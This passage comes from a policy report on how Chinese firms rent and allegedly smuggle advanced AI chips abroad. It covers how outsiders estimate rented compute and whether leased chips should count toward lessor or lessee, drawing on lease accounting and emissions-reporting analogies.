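The two routes also leave different records. A licence application gives officials the number of chips and their destination before anything ships. The Osaka and Johor rentals required no similar filing. Congress could therefore release a figure for the chips that ByteDance and Alibaba wanted to buy, but the public still depends on newspapers and satellite images for information about the ones they rent.

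### Megaspeed and the allegation of smuggling

The case that the US authorities call Operation Gatekeeper concerns smuggling, which means sending chips to China without the required licence, and not renting. Prosecutors allege that a network tried to send at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China. Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* reports that the network's members replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan". The owner of a Houston company pleaded guilty, and the authorities detained two other men.

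The allegations about Megaspeed involve both renting and smuggling. The company began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which summarises a New York Times investigation of October 2025. Megaspeed spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips, and the Times reported that it had allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. In Shilov's summary, the $2 billion is the value of the chips Megaspeed bought, though later accounts often give it as the value of the chips it smuggled. Chinese customers may have used some or all of the chips without moving them to China. According to ChinaTalk, more recent reports put the purchases at $7.5 billion or more.

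Alibaba rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, according to documents that Bloomberg reviewed. Alibaba deals with Megaspeed through a shell company in Singapore, which belongs to a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owns. The Next Web, which describes the documents, reports that the two companies declined to comment or did not respond. Both the rental and the use of a shell company were legal.

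Officials have confirmed little about the diversion of chips beyond an investigation into Megaspeed. The Commerce and Justice Departments issued a joint statement on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened the case in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The following month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed* quotes the departments as promising to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". They announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export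 violations*.

Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports Megaspeed's statement that it complies with all laws and that Alice Huang has left the company. The article also describes a New York Times allegation that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" decision. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

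The licensing data that Congress released contain another link to Megaspeed. Dhar's *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* reports that in April 2026 Nvidia applied to sell more than 40,000 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, which belongs to a network of Chinese companies with ties to Megaspeed. Nvidia maintains that all its shipments were legal and authorised by the government.

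Senior officials disagreed about what to do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several departments had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which would have required a licence for most American sales to it, but that the decision was Commerce's. Much of the publicity in November 2026 concerned personal allegations, which are not evidence about where the chips went.

An inspection can test the claim of smuggling much more easily than the claim of renting. If Megaspeed sent chips to China, its Malaysian data centres should have fewer than it bought, and an inspector with the purchase records could find the shortfall by counting them. If it only rented them out, there would be no shortfall, and even the customer contracts might list only a Singaporean shell company as the customer.

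### What the deals have in common

The documented contracts are much longer than the three-week rentals that an annual count could miss. Oracle's lease to Tencent was for five years, and Massoudi reports that tighter export controls have led to longer terms, higher prices and larger advance payments across the region. But short rentals could be more common than the public cases suggest, because reporters are more likely to hear about multi-year, billion-dollar contracts.

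Suppliers also tend to find the customer before installing the chips. A Malaysian data centre known as A201 will not open until 2027, but the New York Times has reported that it is expected to serve a large Chinese technology company, according to Hindustan Times. It is to contain hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers. An advance payment like Tencent's $2.1 billion can help a supplier pay for such equipment. In these cases the supplier knows who will use the chips when it orders them, so a chip exporter or licensing official could find out by asking at that point.

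A single customer often takes most of the capacity. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from its largest customer, and INF Tech's 32 racks were enough for a substantial training run. Such arrangements are more like leasing a whole cluster than like ordinary cloud business, in which thousands of customers share machines. They make the chips easier to attribute, because identifying the main tenant accounts for most of the site.

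In early November 2026 Nvidia told its cloud customers to sell at least 51% of their capacity to non-Chinese companies, the Financial Times reported. The effect depends on how Nvidia measures the share. A small provider that rents most of its capacity to one Chinese tenant would fail the test. But if Nvidia counts capacity worldwide, a global company such as Oracle could rent an entire Malaysian data centre to ByteDance and still pass easily.

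The customer's name is often hard to find even when the deal is legal. The Next Web reports that companies buying chips for these data centres rarely name their Chinese clients, and that the clients also avoid being linked to the deals. Alibaba had two companies between itself and its contract with Megaspeed, though it could lawfully have signed in its own name at the time.

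## How is rented capacity estimated from the outside?

Cloud providers and their customers seldom publish who rents whose chips, so researchers infer it from evidence produced for other purposes, such as chip sales, power capacity, cloud bills and share prospectuses. No method measures rented capacity directly, and most published figures combine several methods.

### Counting chips and assigning them to owners

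The most complete public count is Epoch AI's data on chip owners. Epoch AI estimates total sales, mainly from chipmakers' revenue and average chip prices, and then divides the chips among buyers.

Nvidia does not publish its sales to each customer, so Epoch AI estimates the shares. Nvidia has told investors several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts estimate how that half divides among them. They put Microsoft at about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024, or roughly 21% of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI then compares the shares with the buyers' capital spending. If Meta had kept its 2024 share of 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, even though Meta was expanding its AI work, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. To account for uncertainty, Epoch AI runs a Monte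 Carlo model that draws the uncertain inputs at random many times, and it publishes the median and a 90% range. Custom chips are easier to assign because Google's TPUs go to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon and Huawei's chips to China.

Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that, by this count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

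Epoch AI uses "owner" loosely. It wants to know which companies control compute, so it applies no strict legal or financial test and may credit a technology company with chips that partly belong to a joint venture. It always counts rented chips as the cloud company's. If Oracle rents a Malaysian cluster to ByteDance, the chips count as Oracle's, and the data do not record that they are in Malaysia. Smaller lessors are grouped under "Other", along with dozens of specialist AI clouds, government-backed projects and companies that buy their own machines. The overview of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* warns that the data track ownership, not usage, so China's 5% excludes every chip that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates separately.

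The count also includes chips that nobody can use yet. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Installation can take months longer. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but had only about 3.4 million running.

Estimating who uses compute takes more assumptions than estimating who owns it. Google is one of the better-documented lessors. Alphabet, its parent company, has said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind's own models used 35% of that half, with a range of 20 to 61%. The remaining 65% would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents (3.42 million × 0.5 × 0.65), which Google either rented to outsiders or used to serve other developers' models. The uncertainty in DeepMind's share alone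 puts the result between about 0.7 million and 1.4 million.

### Matching data centres to their tenants

Researchers can also estimate a data center's capacity from its power supply and chip type, and then look for evidence of who uses it.

For Anthropic, most of this evidence concerns two Amazon sites. Many reports link Project Rainier, which has about 470,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. At least one industry analyst also attributes a second site to Anthropic, in Mississippi, with about 200,000. Epoch AI considers this likely, but less certain than the link to Project Rainier. Including the Mississippi site raises the estimate of Anthropic's capacity across the two sites by more than 40%.

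ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's site data to calculate that capacity at Southeast Asian sites in Johor and Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese grew by about 0.7 million H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. A site's capacity is easier to establish than who rents it. For example, one customer, presumably ByteDance, accounts for 69% of DayOne's revenue. If revenue is proportional to chips, which it may not be, attributing all the capacity in DayOne's buildings to ByteDance would overstate ByteDance's use by almost half. The error would matter less for a national total if DayOne's other tenants are also Chinese.

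The method can fail when an intermediary rents the capacity. ChinaTalk reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia from Bridge Data Centres. Bridge's records would have shown a Singaporean tenant regardless of who used the chips.

Site data also miss small deals. Epoch AI's map of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's AI compute, and a Chinese start-up that rents a few hundred chips from a European cloud provider will not show up on it.

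### Working back from power and from demand

If a developer discloses its power use, researchers can estimate its computing capacity without knowing who owns the chips. OpenAI has reported using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's additions each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, and divides the power by what each type of chip draws, including its share of the server and other equipment. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents. The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI puts a 90% chance on it covering only the computing equipment.

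Anthropic had not published a figure for its capacity, so Epoch AI used an investor memo in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. At 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, that comes to about 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI widened its range because OpenAI, a competitor writing to its own investors, is not a neutral source.

No one discloses power use for China as a whole. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a demand-side analysis from April 2026, therefore estimates how much computing the country's models and users need:

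1. Serving chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 of them.
3. Training takes about 298 million chip-hours a year. A training chip that runs for four months a year at 80% utilisation supplies 2,336 hours, so this requires another 128,000 chips.
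4. The total, about 558,000, is the minimum that China needs to have installed. ChinaTalk assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, and divides by 0.2 to get 2.8 million.

Many of the inputs are guesses. The estimate for business use, the largest category of inference at about 50,000 H100-equivalents, assumes that Chinese demand is 40% of American demand. The result depends most on the last step, which assumes what share of the fleet is working. The final estimate is 5.6 million if that share is 10% and 1.9 million if it is 30%.

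The last step also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips idle between requests or training runs, but ChinaTalk then divides it by the share of chips working. Dividing only the working chips (237,000 for inference and an average of about 34,000 for training) by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

In principle, rented capacity is estimated Chinese demand for chips minus the chips inside China. ChinaTalk's companion article puts the chips inside China at about 1.8 million, which leaves 1 million rented. But the demand range of 1.9 to 5.6 million leaves 0.1 to 3.8 million, and the corrected calculation leaves none. Chinese companies certainly do rent chips, so the demand method is too imprecise to measure how many.

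### What contracts and company filings add

Companies that sell shares to the public have to describe their large financial commitments, so a developer that rents its compute must disclose much about its leases. Anthropic filed its public prospectus on 26 October 2026. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports from the filing that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year and, by 30 June, had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started. Six months earlier, such leases totaled about $50 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026).

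The prospectus also lists minimum payments to suppliers, which Hindustan Times puts at $114.5 billion to Google by 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by 2036, and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Tom's Hardware calculates from the prospectus that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use.

Totals are harder to establish. Reuters reported in September, citing a confidential draft, that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) takes its figure from the public filing. According to UA.News, that figure combines $417 billion in signed agreements with up to $150 billion of capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031. A later press tally reached $807 billion, including deals whose final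 cost depends on how much capacity the suppliers deliver. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) attributes the tally to the New York Times, while IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) attributes it to MarketWatch. In an amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for data centres alone.

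The September and November totals differ partly because Anthropic signed new deals, and partly because they cover different periods and treat conditional payments differently. The difference does not mean that Anthropic's computing capacity doubled. Of the $900.9 billion, only $70.7 billion, about 8%, falls due in the year after 30 September 2026. Most of the rest is for chips that Anthropic does not have yet, including some that have not been made.

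Suppliers' filings can fill gaps, but the information is scattered. Cape Fear Advisors traced Anthropic's obligations through the accounts of several other companies. The data-centre company TeraWulf reported a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, for delivery in 2027 and 2028. The cloud company CoreWeave announced a multi-year deal with Anthropic in a press release but did not mention it in any of its filings with the US securities regulator. The deal is reportedly worth $6.8 billion.

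Disclosures about how much revenue comes from a cloud company's largest customers are often more useful than its contracts. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's two largest customers provided 45% and 20% of its $2 billion revenue, and no other customer provided more than 10%. Epoch AI is almost certain that the two are Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta had signed a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave, but under the 10% limit it must have been paying at most $200 million a quarter, or $800 million a year. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $1.34 an hour, that would rent at most about 68,000 H100-equivalents. An estimate based only on the contract announcement would have been roughly three times as high.

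A large customer may rent out the capacity it leases. Microsoft does this with capacity from specialist clouds, so CoreWeave's 45% does not show who uses the chips. Chipmakers sometimes know more. Nvidia evidently had a good idea of who was using at least some of the chips it had sold to others. It told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed meaningfully to its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

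Adding up filings along a lease chain counts the same capacity more than once, as adding up declarations would. Creative Strategies' *AI Server Demand Is Becoming Three Markets* describes one cluster that passes from a specialist cloud company to a larger cloud company and then to an AI developer. All three may report a commitment for it.

### Why dollars convert poorly into chips

To convert spending into chips, an analyst divides it by the price of an hour's use and the number of hours:

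**H100-equivalents = spending ÷ (price per H100-equivalent-hour × hours)**

Rented capacity is hard to estimate from spending because the hourly price is uncertain. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure over the 4,344 hours of the first half of 2026. At $1.20 an hour, the low end of what Epoch AI thinks Meta pays on long contracts, that would rent an average of 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At $2.35, SemiAnalysis' price for an H100 on a one-year contract, it would rent about 880,000. Anthropic's actual price is confidential and depends on the length of its contracts and its mix of chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than an Nvidia GB200 with similar rated speed. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD but does not disclose the proportions.

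Epoch AI tested the method on OpenAI, for which it had both spending and power figures. The two estimates for the end of 2025 were close, at 1.64 million H100-equivalents from spending and 1.74 million from power. For the end of 2024, they were further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. The figures for Anthropic are harder to reconcile. Its reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but its estimated power capacity at the end of the year was about 75% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, or one of the figures may be wrong.

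Capital spending is also an imperfect measure of computing capacity. Oracle's capital spending was about half of Meta's in 2025, but Oracle leases its data centres and spends most of the money on computing equipment, so each dollar it spends probably buys more chips than a dollar of Meta's.

Long commitments are the hardest to convert from dollars into computing capacity, because they can include buildings, power and chips at prices that nobody knows yet. The conversion would be easier if companies disclosed megawatts. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports from the confidential draft that Anthropic's $417 billion of commitments covered 3.5 gigawatts. If all of that power goes to computing equipment, it would run about 3 million H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Anthropic's 2025 fleet, or 4.2 million if every chip were a GB200,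 and later chips should raise the number further. This range is wide, but narrower than any estimate based on the $417 billion.

### How much do Chinese companies rent?

There are four estimates from 2026 of how much compute Chinese companies rent. The earliest is in ChinaTalk's April article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* It adds up likely capacity at known projects, of which the largest and most uncertain is a cluster that Oracle supplies to ByteDance in Johor. It also includes allowances for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The range is 0.6 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and the median is about 1.03 million, over a third of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million total for China. ChinaTalk called this part of its work "the mother of all uncertainties". It asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served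 Chinese companies, and none would answer.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), published in May, sets upper and lower bounds on Chinese rentals of US compute. The upper bound starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers sold from 2022 to 2025. King subtracts sales to China and to companies without a cloud business, then the capacity that American frontier developers use, and then other chips that are not for rent. About 9 million remain. This is the most that Chinese companies could rent, and King does not suggest that they rent close to that much. The lower bound, 670,000 H100-equivalents, comes from press reports of actual rentals and would raise China's compute by over 60%. King considers it close to the truth if the reports are accurate. That seems optimistic, since reporters probably missed some deals.

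In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that Chinese companies would have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ServerNews, a Russian technology site that cites the South China Morning Post, reports the figures without a margin of error. China's total compute would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents over the same period, and about 65% of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips. If all the rented chips are American designs, rentals would supply about half of that American-designed compute. The 2027 rental figure could be far too high because the forecast came out before the remote-access rule.

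ChinaTalk's November estimate, based on a new model, was that rentals made up about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute that China could use to train the most advanced models. That third was about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk offers the numbers as illustrative and gives no range.

| Estimate | Rented capacity (H100-equivalents) | Total including rentals | Rented share | Uncertainty |
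|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | 36% | 0.6 to 1.8 million |
| King, May 2026 | 670,000 | About 1.8 million (implied) | About 38% | Up to 9 million |
| Institute for Progress, for 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% | No range reported |
| Institute for Progress, for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% | No range reported |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026, all compute | At least 1.2 million | About 6 million (implied) | About 20% | "Illustrative" |
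| ChinaTalk, November 2026, frontier-usable | 1.2 million | About 3.6 million (implied) | About 33% | "Illustrative" |

### Why the estimates differ

Between April and November, ChinaTalk's estimate of rented capacity rose slightly while its estimate of China's total capacity roughly doubled, so the rented share fell from over a third to a fifth. Measured against the April total, the November figure for rentals would have been 43%. Some of the growth in the total is real, since Chinese companies kept acquiring chips, and some comes from the change of model.

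King's "over 60%" is a percentage of the chips China owns, not of owned and rented chips combined. If rented chips equal 60% of owned chips, they make up 38% of the combined total. That is almost the same share as ChinaTalk found in April, though King counts only two-thirds as many rented chips. The 60% implies that China owned about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which matches Epoch AI's ownership data. ChinaTalk's April figure for chips in China was about 1.8 million, partly because it included 452,000 smuggled chips.

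Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), "roughly a third of China's total compute". That total excludes rentals, so Epoch AI's third for smuggling and ChinaTalk's third for renting can't be added together to get two-thirds of China's compute.

Researchers disagree more about the chips inside China than about the rented ones. Their 2026 estimates for rentals range from 0.67 million to 1.2 million, less than a factor of two. Without rentals, estimates of China's total range from about 1.1 million in King's article to about 4.8 million in ChinaTalk's November model, though King's figure is for an earlier date. The estimates from the Institute for Progress and ChinaTalk are a month apart and still differ by about 1.2 million.

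The agreement among the four rental estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they draw on the same few newspaper investigations and often on Epoch AI's data. If reporters have missed a large part of the market, all four may be too low. ChinaTalk suspects that the biggest gap is in small AI clouds, having heard many stories of persistent Chinese requests to rent from them.

Estimates also differ in what they count as rented. ChinaTalk's April count includes clusters that Chinese companies built for themselves abroad, which may contain chips they own. It also measures the capacity Chinese companies can access, some of which other customers might be using. For its November analysis of frontier compute, ChinaTalk counted only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia, with about 2,300 chips, is just above that threshold, and the count could miss thousands of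 smaller rentals.

ChinaTalk's two articles also conflict on what rented chips can be used for. According to the April article, Chinese companies probably could not use them for large-scale training because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. The November article counts them as usable for frontier work. This is more convincing, because the heavy traffic in training runs between chips in the same cluster, and engineers in China mainly need to send instructions and fetch results.

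The estimates are also hard to reconcile across dates. ChinaTalk put rentals at 1.03 million in April, and it counted 0.7 million added at probable Chinese sites in Johor and Batam between January and October. If even half of that arrived after the April estimate, the total should have reached about 1.4 million by November. Either the April figure included capacity that was not yet running, or one of the estimates is wrong.

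A SemiAnalysis forecast cited by ChinaTalk also points to a higher figure. Before the remote-access rule, SemiAnalysis expected overseas leasing by large Chinese cloud companies to double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, which implies a starting capacity of nearly 2 gigawatts. At 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, that starting capacity would be about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, near the top of ChinaTalk's April range. But the gigawatt figures may include cooling or space that has no chips yet, so the forecast does not rule out the lower estimates.

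### Counting a rented chip in two countries

An estimate that credits rented chips to China should also subtract them from the total of the country where they were counted before. Suppose a host country's data centres hold 1.2 million H100-equivalents, Chinese companies rent 1 million of them, and China has 1.8 million at home. Crediting the rented chips to China raises its total to 2.8 million and should lower the host's to 200,000.

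| How the chips are counted | Host country | China | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| By location | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |
| By user | 0.2 million | 2.8 million | 3.0 million |
| Rented chips in both totals | 1.2 million | 2.8 million | 4.0 million |

Counting the rented chips in both totals inflates the sum by a third. It also makes the host look like a substantial AI power, although its own companies and other customers have only 200,000 H100-equivalents between them. This problem is most likely in Southeast Asian countries with many Chinese tenants.

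Double counting matters less for the global total, because an extra million would raise a total of 20 million by 5%. The American lead over China depends more on whether China is credited with the rented chips at all than on whether they are counted twice. King attributes about 16 million H100-equivalents to American cloud companies, almost nine times the 1.8 million in China. If Chinese customers rent 1 million of the American chips, counting those as China's instead cuts the ratio to 5.4 to one, and counting them on both sides cuts it to 5.7 to one.

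## Should leased capacity count for the lessor, the lessee or both?

An official who wants to find everyone with access to advanced chips should list both the lessor and the lessee. If the goal is to enforce a limit, the official has to count each chip toward only one party's limit, or the same chip will be counted twice.

Suppose a lessor, L, owns 100,000 chips in one data centre. It reserves 40,000 for a developer, A, which passes 10,000 of those on to another company, B. L uses the remaining 60,000 for its own work but also rents them out on demand, and a customer, C, uses 5,000 of them on average. An official could attribute these chips by legal title, location, operational control, reserved right to use, or metered use.

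| Basis | L | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal title | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Location | – | – | – | – | 100,000, all for the host country |
| Operational control, if L runs the machines | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Reserved right, net of chips passed on | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Metered use, if all chips are busy | 55,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
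| Gross holdings | 100,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 150,000 |

The last row is the result if each company reports every chip it owns or has reserved, including those it has passed on.

### What each basis tracks

Legal title is the easiest basis to document because companies already keep invoices and asset registers for their auditors. It suits rules against smuggling and resale, since the owner decides where a chip goes when a lease ends. But a limit on ownership would count the chips OpenAI trains on against its main suppliers, which Epoch AI identifies as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A developer that owned more chips than the limit allowed could also sell them to a financing company and rent them back without moving them. Such arrangements already exist for ordinary commercial reasons. In one of Anthropic's buildouts, for example, a special-purpose vehicle owns the chips.

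Location matters for enforcement because a government can seize, inspect or disconnect only the chips it can reach. An inspector can compare recorded addresses and serial numbers with the machines in the racks. Moving a large cluster to avoid a count would be slow and expensive. But a company can avoid a limit at home by using chips in another country, as INF Tech did from Shanghai.

Counting by operational control assigns chips to the company that controls who can log in to the machines and can switch them off, which makes it the best placed to notice and stop a forbidden training run. If A ran its 40,000 chips itself, L would have 60,000 and A 40,000, but B would still have none. Operational control is shown by service contracts and lists of administrator accounts, which are harder to audit than invoices. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial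 Intelligence Diffusion* also notes that several companies may share the work of operating the machines. A tenant could exploit this by hiring a contractor as the nominal operator and telling it what to do.

A reserved right indicates what a company could do at short notice, such as start a large training run. To count it, an official needs the contracts, including any subleases, with their start and end dates. Companies could make the contracts vague, for example by promising a customer "priority" instead of a number of chips. They could also spread reservations among affiliates, so the count has to cover everything under one ultimate parent. C has no reservation, so this method attributes no leased capacity to it, even if L has never turned it away.

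Metered use is the measure closest to the computation that goes into a model. Lessors have billing records of their customers' chip-hours, but L doesn't bill itself, so its figure of 55,000 comes from internal logs. A customer can hide some of its use by opening accounts in other names. The main weakness is that use is known only afterwards. If a developer reserved a million chips and left them idle, its count would be zero until it started training.

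### When double counting is an error

Gross reporting is harmless when nobody adds up the numbers. After an incident, an official may want to know who could have been running a model in L's data centre, and the answer should include L, A, B and C. It should include A even for the 10,000 chips A passed on to B, because L may never have heard of B. B's share is large enough to matter, since if the chips are H100s, their aggregate TPP is about 158 million, 13 times the threshold in the US remote-access rule.

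In a cap or a national total, the same overlap is an error. If an agreement limited these companies to 120,000 chips between them, their gross reports would add up to 150,000 and put them in breach, although only 100,000 chips exist. Double counting can also loosen a limit. If no company may hold more than a quarter of all chips, A's net 30,000 is over the limit of 25,000 based on the true total, but under the limit of 37,500 based on the inflated one.

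A simple subtraction removes the overlap:

**net holding = chips owned + chips rented in − chips rented out**

L has 100,000 − 40,000 = 60,000 chips, A has 40,000 − 10,000 = 30,000, and B has 10,000. The net holdings add up to the number of chips that exist, however long the chain, because every rental is added once and subtracted once.

This works only if both sides of each rental report. If L deducts A's 40,000 but A is abroad and files nothing, L and B together report 70,000, and 30,000 chips go uncounted. Gross reporting tends to overcount chips, while net reporting tends to undercount them. A regulator could guard against undercounting by letting a lessor deduct only the chips that a named lessee has accepted in its own filing. Until then, the chips would count towards the lessor's total. This would give L a reason to make sure that A reports, though officials would still have to match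 the two filings.

### How accountants decide who controls a leased asset

Accountants have long had to decide whether a rented aircraft or shop belongs in the lessee's accounts. Companies in much of the world follow the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 16 Leases* (IFRS 16). The American standard, ASC 842, defines a lease in nearly the same way.

Under IFRS 16, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control over the use of an identified asset for a period of time, in exchange for payment. The customer has control if it gets substantially all the economic benefits of using the asset and can direct how and for what purpose to use it. There is no identified asset if the supplier has a "substantive" right to substitute another, meaning that the supplier can make the swap throughout the period and stands to gain from it.

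Two of the contracts described in the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 16 Leases Illustrative Examples* resemble cloud computing. The first is a lease in which the customer gets three specified fibres in a cable between Hong Kong and Tokyo for 15 years, connects its own equipment and decides what data to send. The second gives the customer capacity equal to three of the cable's 15 fibres, but the supplier chooses which fibres carry the traffic. It is not a lease because the customer's share is not physically distinct from the rest.

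By the same reasoning, A has a lease if L gives it a particular hall with 40,000 chips, but probably not if L promises 40,000 chips' worth of capacity from a shared pool. Some contracts fall in between. L might reserve the right to move A to another hall, but moving a large training job could cost L more than it gained. The right would then not be substantive, as in an example about an aircraft that is expensive to refit. The standard also favours finding a lease, because a customer that can't readily tell whether the supplier's right is substantive must presume that it is not. In 2023 the committee that interprets the standard considered a case in which a supplier of electric bus batteries could swap them at any time but would gain from doing so only after three years. It concluded that each battery was an identified asset.

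Two parts of this approach are useful for compute. First, accountants distinguish between running an asset and deciding what it is for. If a supplier crews and maintains a ship but the customer decides where it sails and what it carries, the customer controls its use. Restrictions such as a ban on sailing into pirate waters do not change that. Likewise, a cloud customer can control the use of servers that the cloud company maintains, even if the company bans certain uses. Second, the same machine may appear in both parties' accounts as different items. The lessee records a right to use it. A lessor that keeps most of the risks and rewards of ownership records the machine itself, separately from equipment for its own use.

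The comparison fails because chips are largely interchangeable. A can train the same model on 40,000 chips from a shared pool as on 40,000 in a named hall, if the links between the chips are equally fast. If a compute rule copied the definition in IFRS 16, A could reduce its count from 40,000 to zero by accepting a clause that lets L choose the machines. Anthropic already has commitments of both kinds, equipment leases and minimum payments to cloud companies, and a regulator would want to count the capacity from both.

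IFRS 16 also lets lessees keep leases of 12 months or less off the balance sheet. Frontier training runs take less than a year, so a developer could rent an entire cluster for one run and never record it as an asset. Leased assets that do appear on the balance sheet are valued in money, so a lessee that negotiated a lower price would seem to have less compute than another lessee with the same chips.

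### How greenhouse-gas accounting lets two parties report

The GHG Protocol, a widely used set of standards for emissions reporting, divides a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, scope 2 covers emissions from the energy it buys, and scope 3 covers all other emissions from its supply chain and customers. Emissions from a leased asset belong in scope 1 or 2 of the party that controls it, and the other party can report the same emissions in scope 3. Lessees report them under category 8, upstream leased assets, and lessors under category 13, downstream leased assets (GHG Protocol, 2022).

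The overlap is deliberate, because both parties can reduce the emissions. A landlord can install better equipment, and a tenant can use it less. The overlap does no harm as long as nobody adds scope 3 emissions to scope 1 emissions.

Compute reports could have separate columns in the same way. L would enter 60,000 chips under "held for own use or on-demand customers" and 40,000 under "reserved for others". A would enter 30,000 in the first column and 10,000 in the second, and B would enter 10,000 in the first. The first column would add up to 100,000, and officials could use the second to trace the chain of leases.

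The scopes prevent double counting only when both parties draw the boundary in the same place, but the GHG Protocol lets each company choose whether to draw it by share of ownership, financial control or operational control. If a landlord uses financial control and its tenant uses operational control, both may count the same boiler in scope 1. If the choices are reversed, perhaps neither will. That is tolerable in a sustainability report, but a company facing a cap on compute would choose whichever method gave it the lowest number, so a regulator would have to impose a single method.

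The boundary has been hard to settle even without a cap. In May 2025, a GHG Protocol working group was revising the rules on operational control. The agenda in *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 2, Meeting #7* (2025) set aside 65 minutes of a two-hour meeting for case studies on operational control and leased assets.

Emissions also differ from computing capacity because they are a flow. A leased boiler that nobody switches on emits nothing, so leaving it out of the total is correct. An idle cluster performs no computation either, but its tenant could start a training run on it tomorrow.

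### Subleases, idle chips and other difficult contracts

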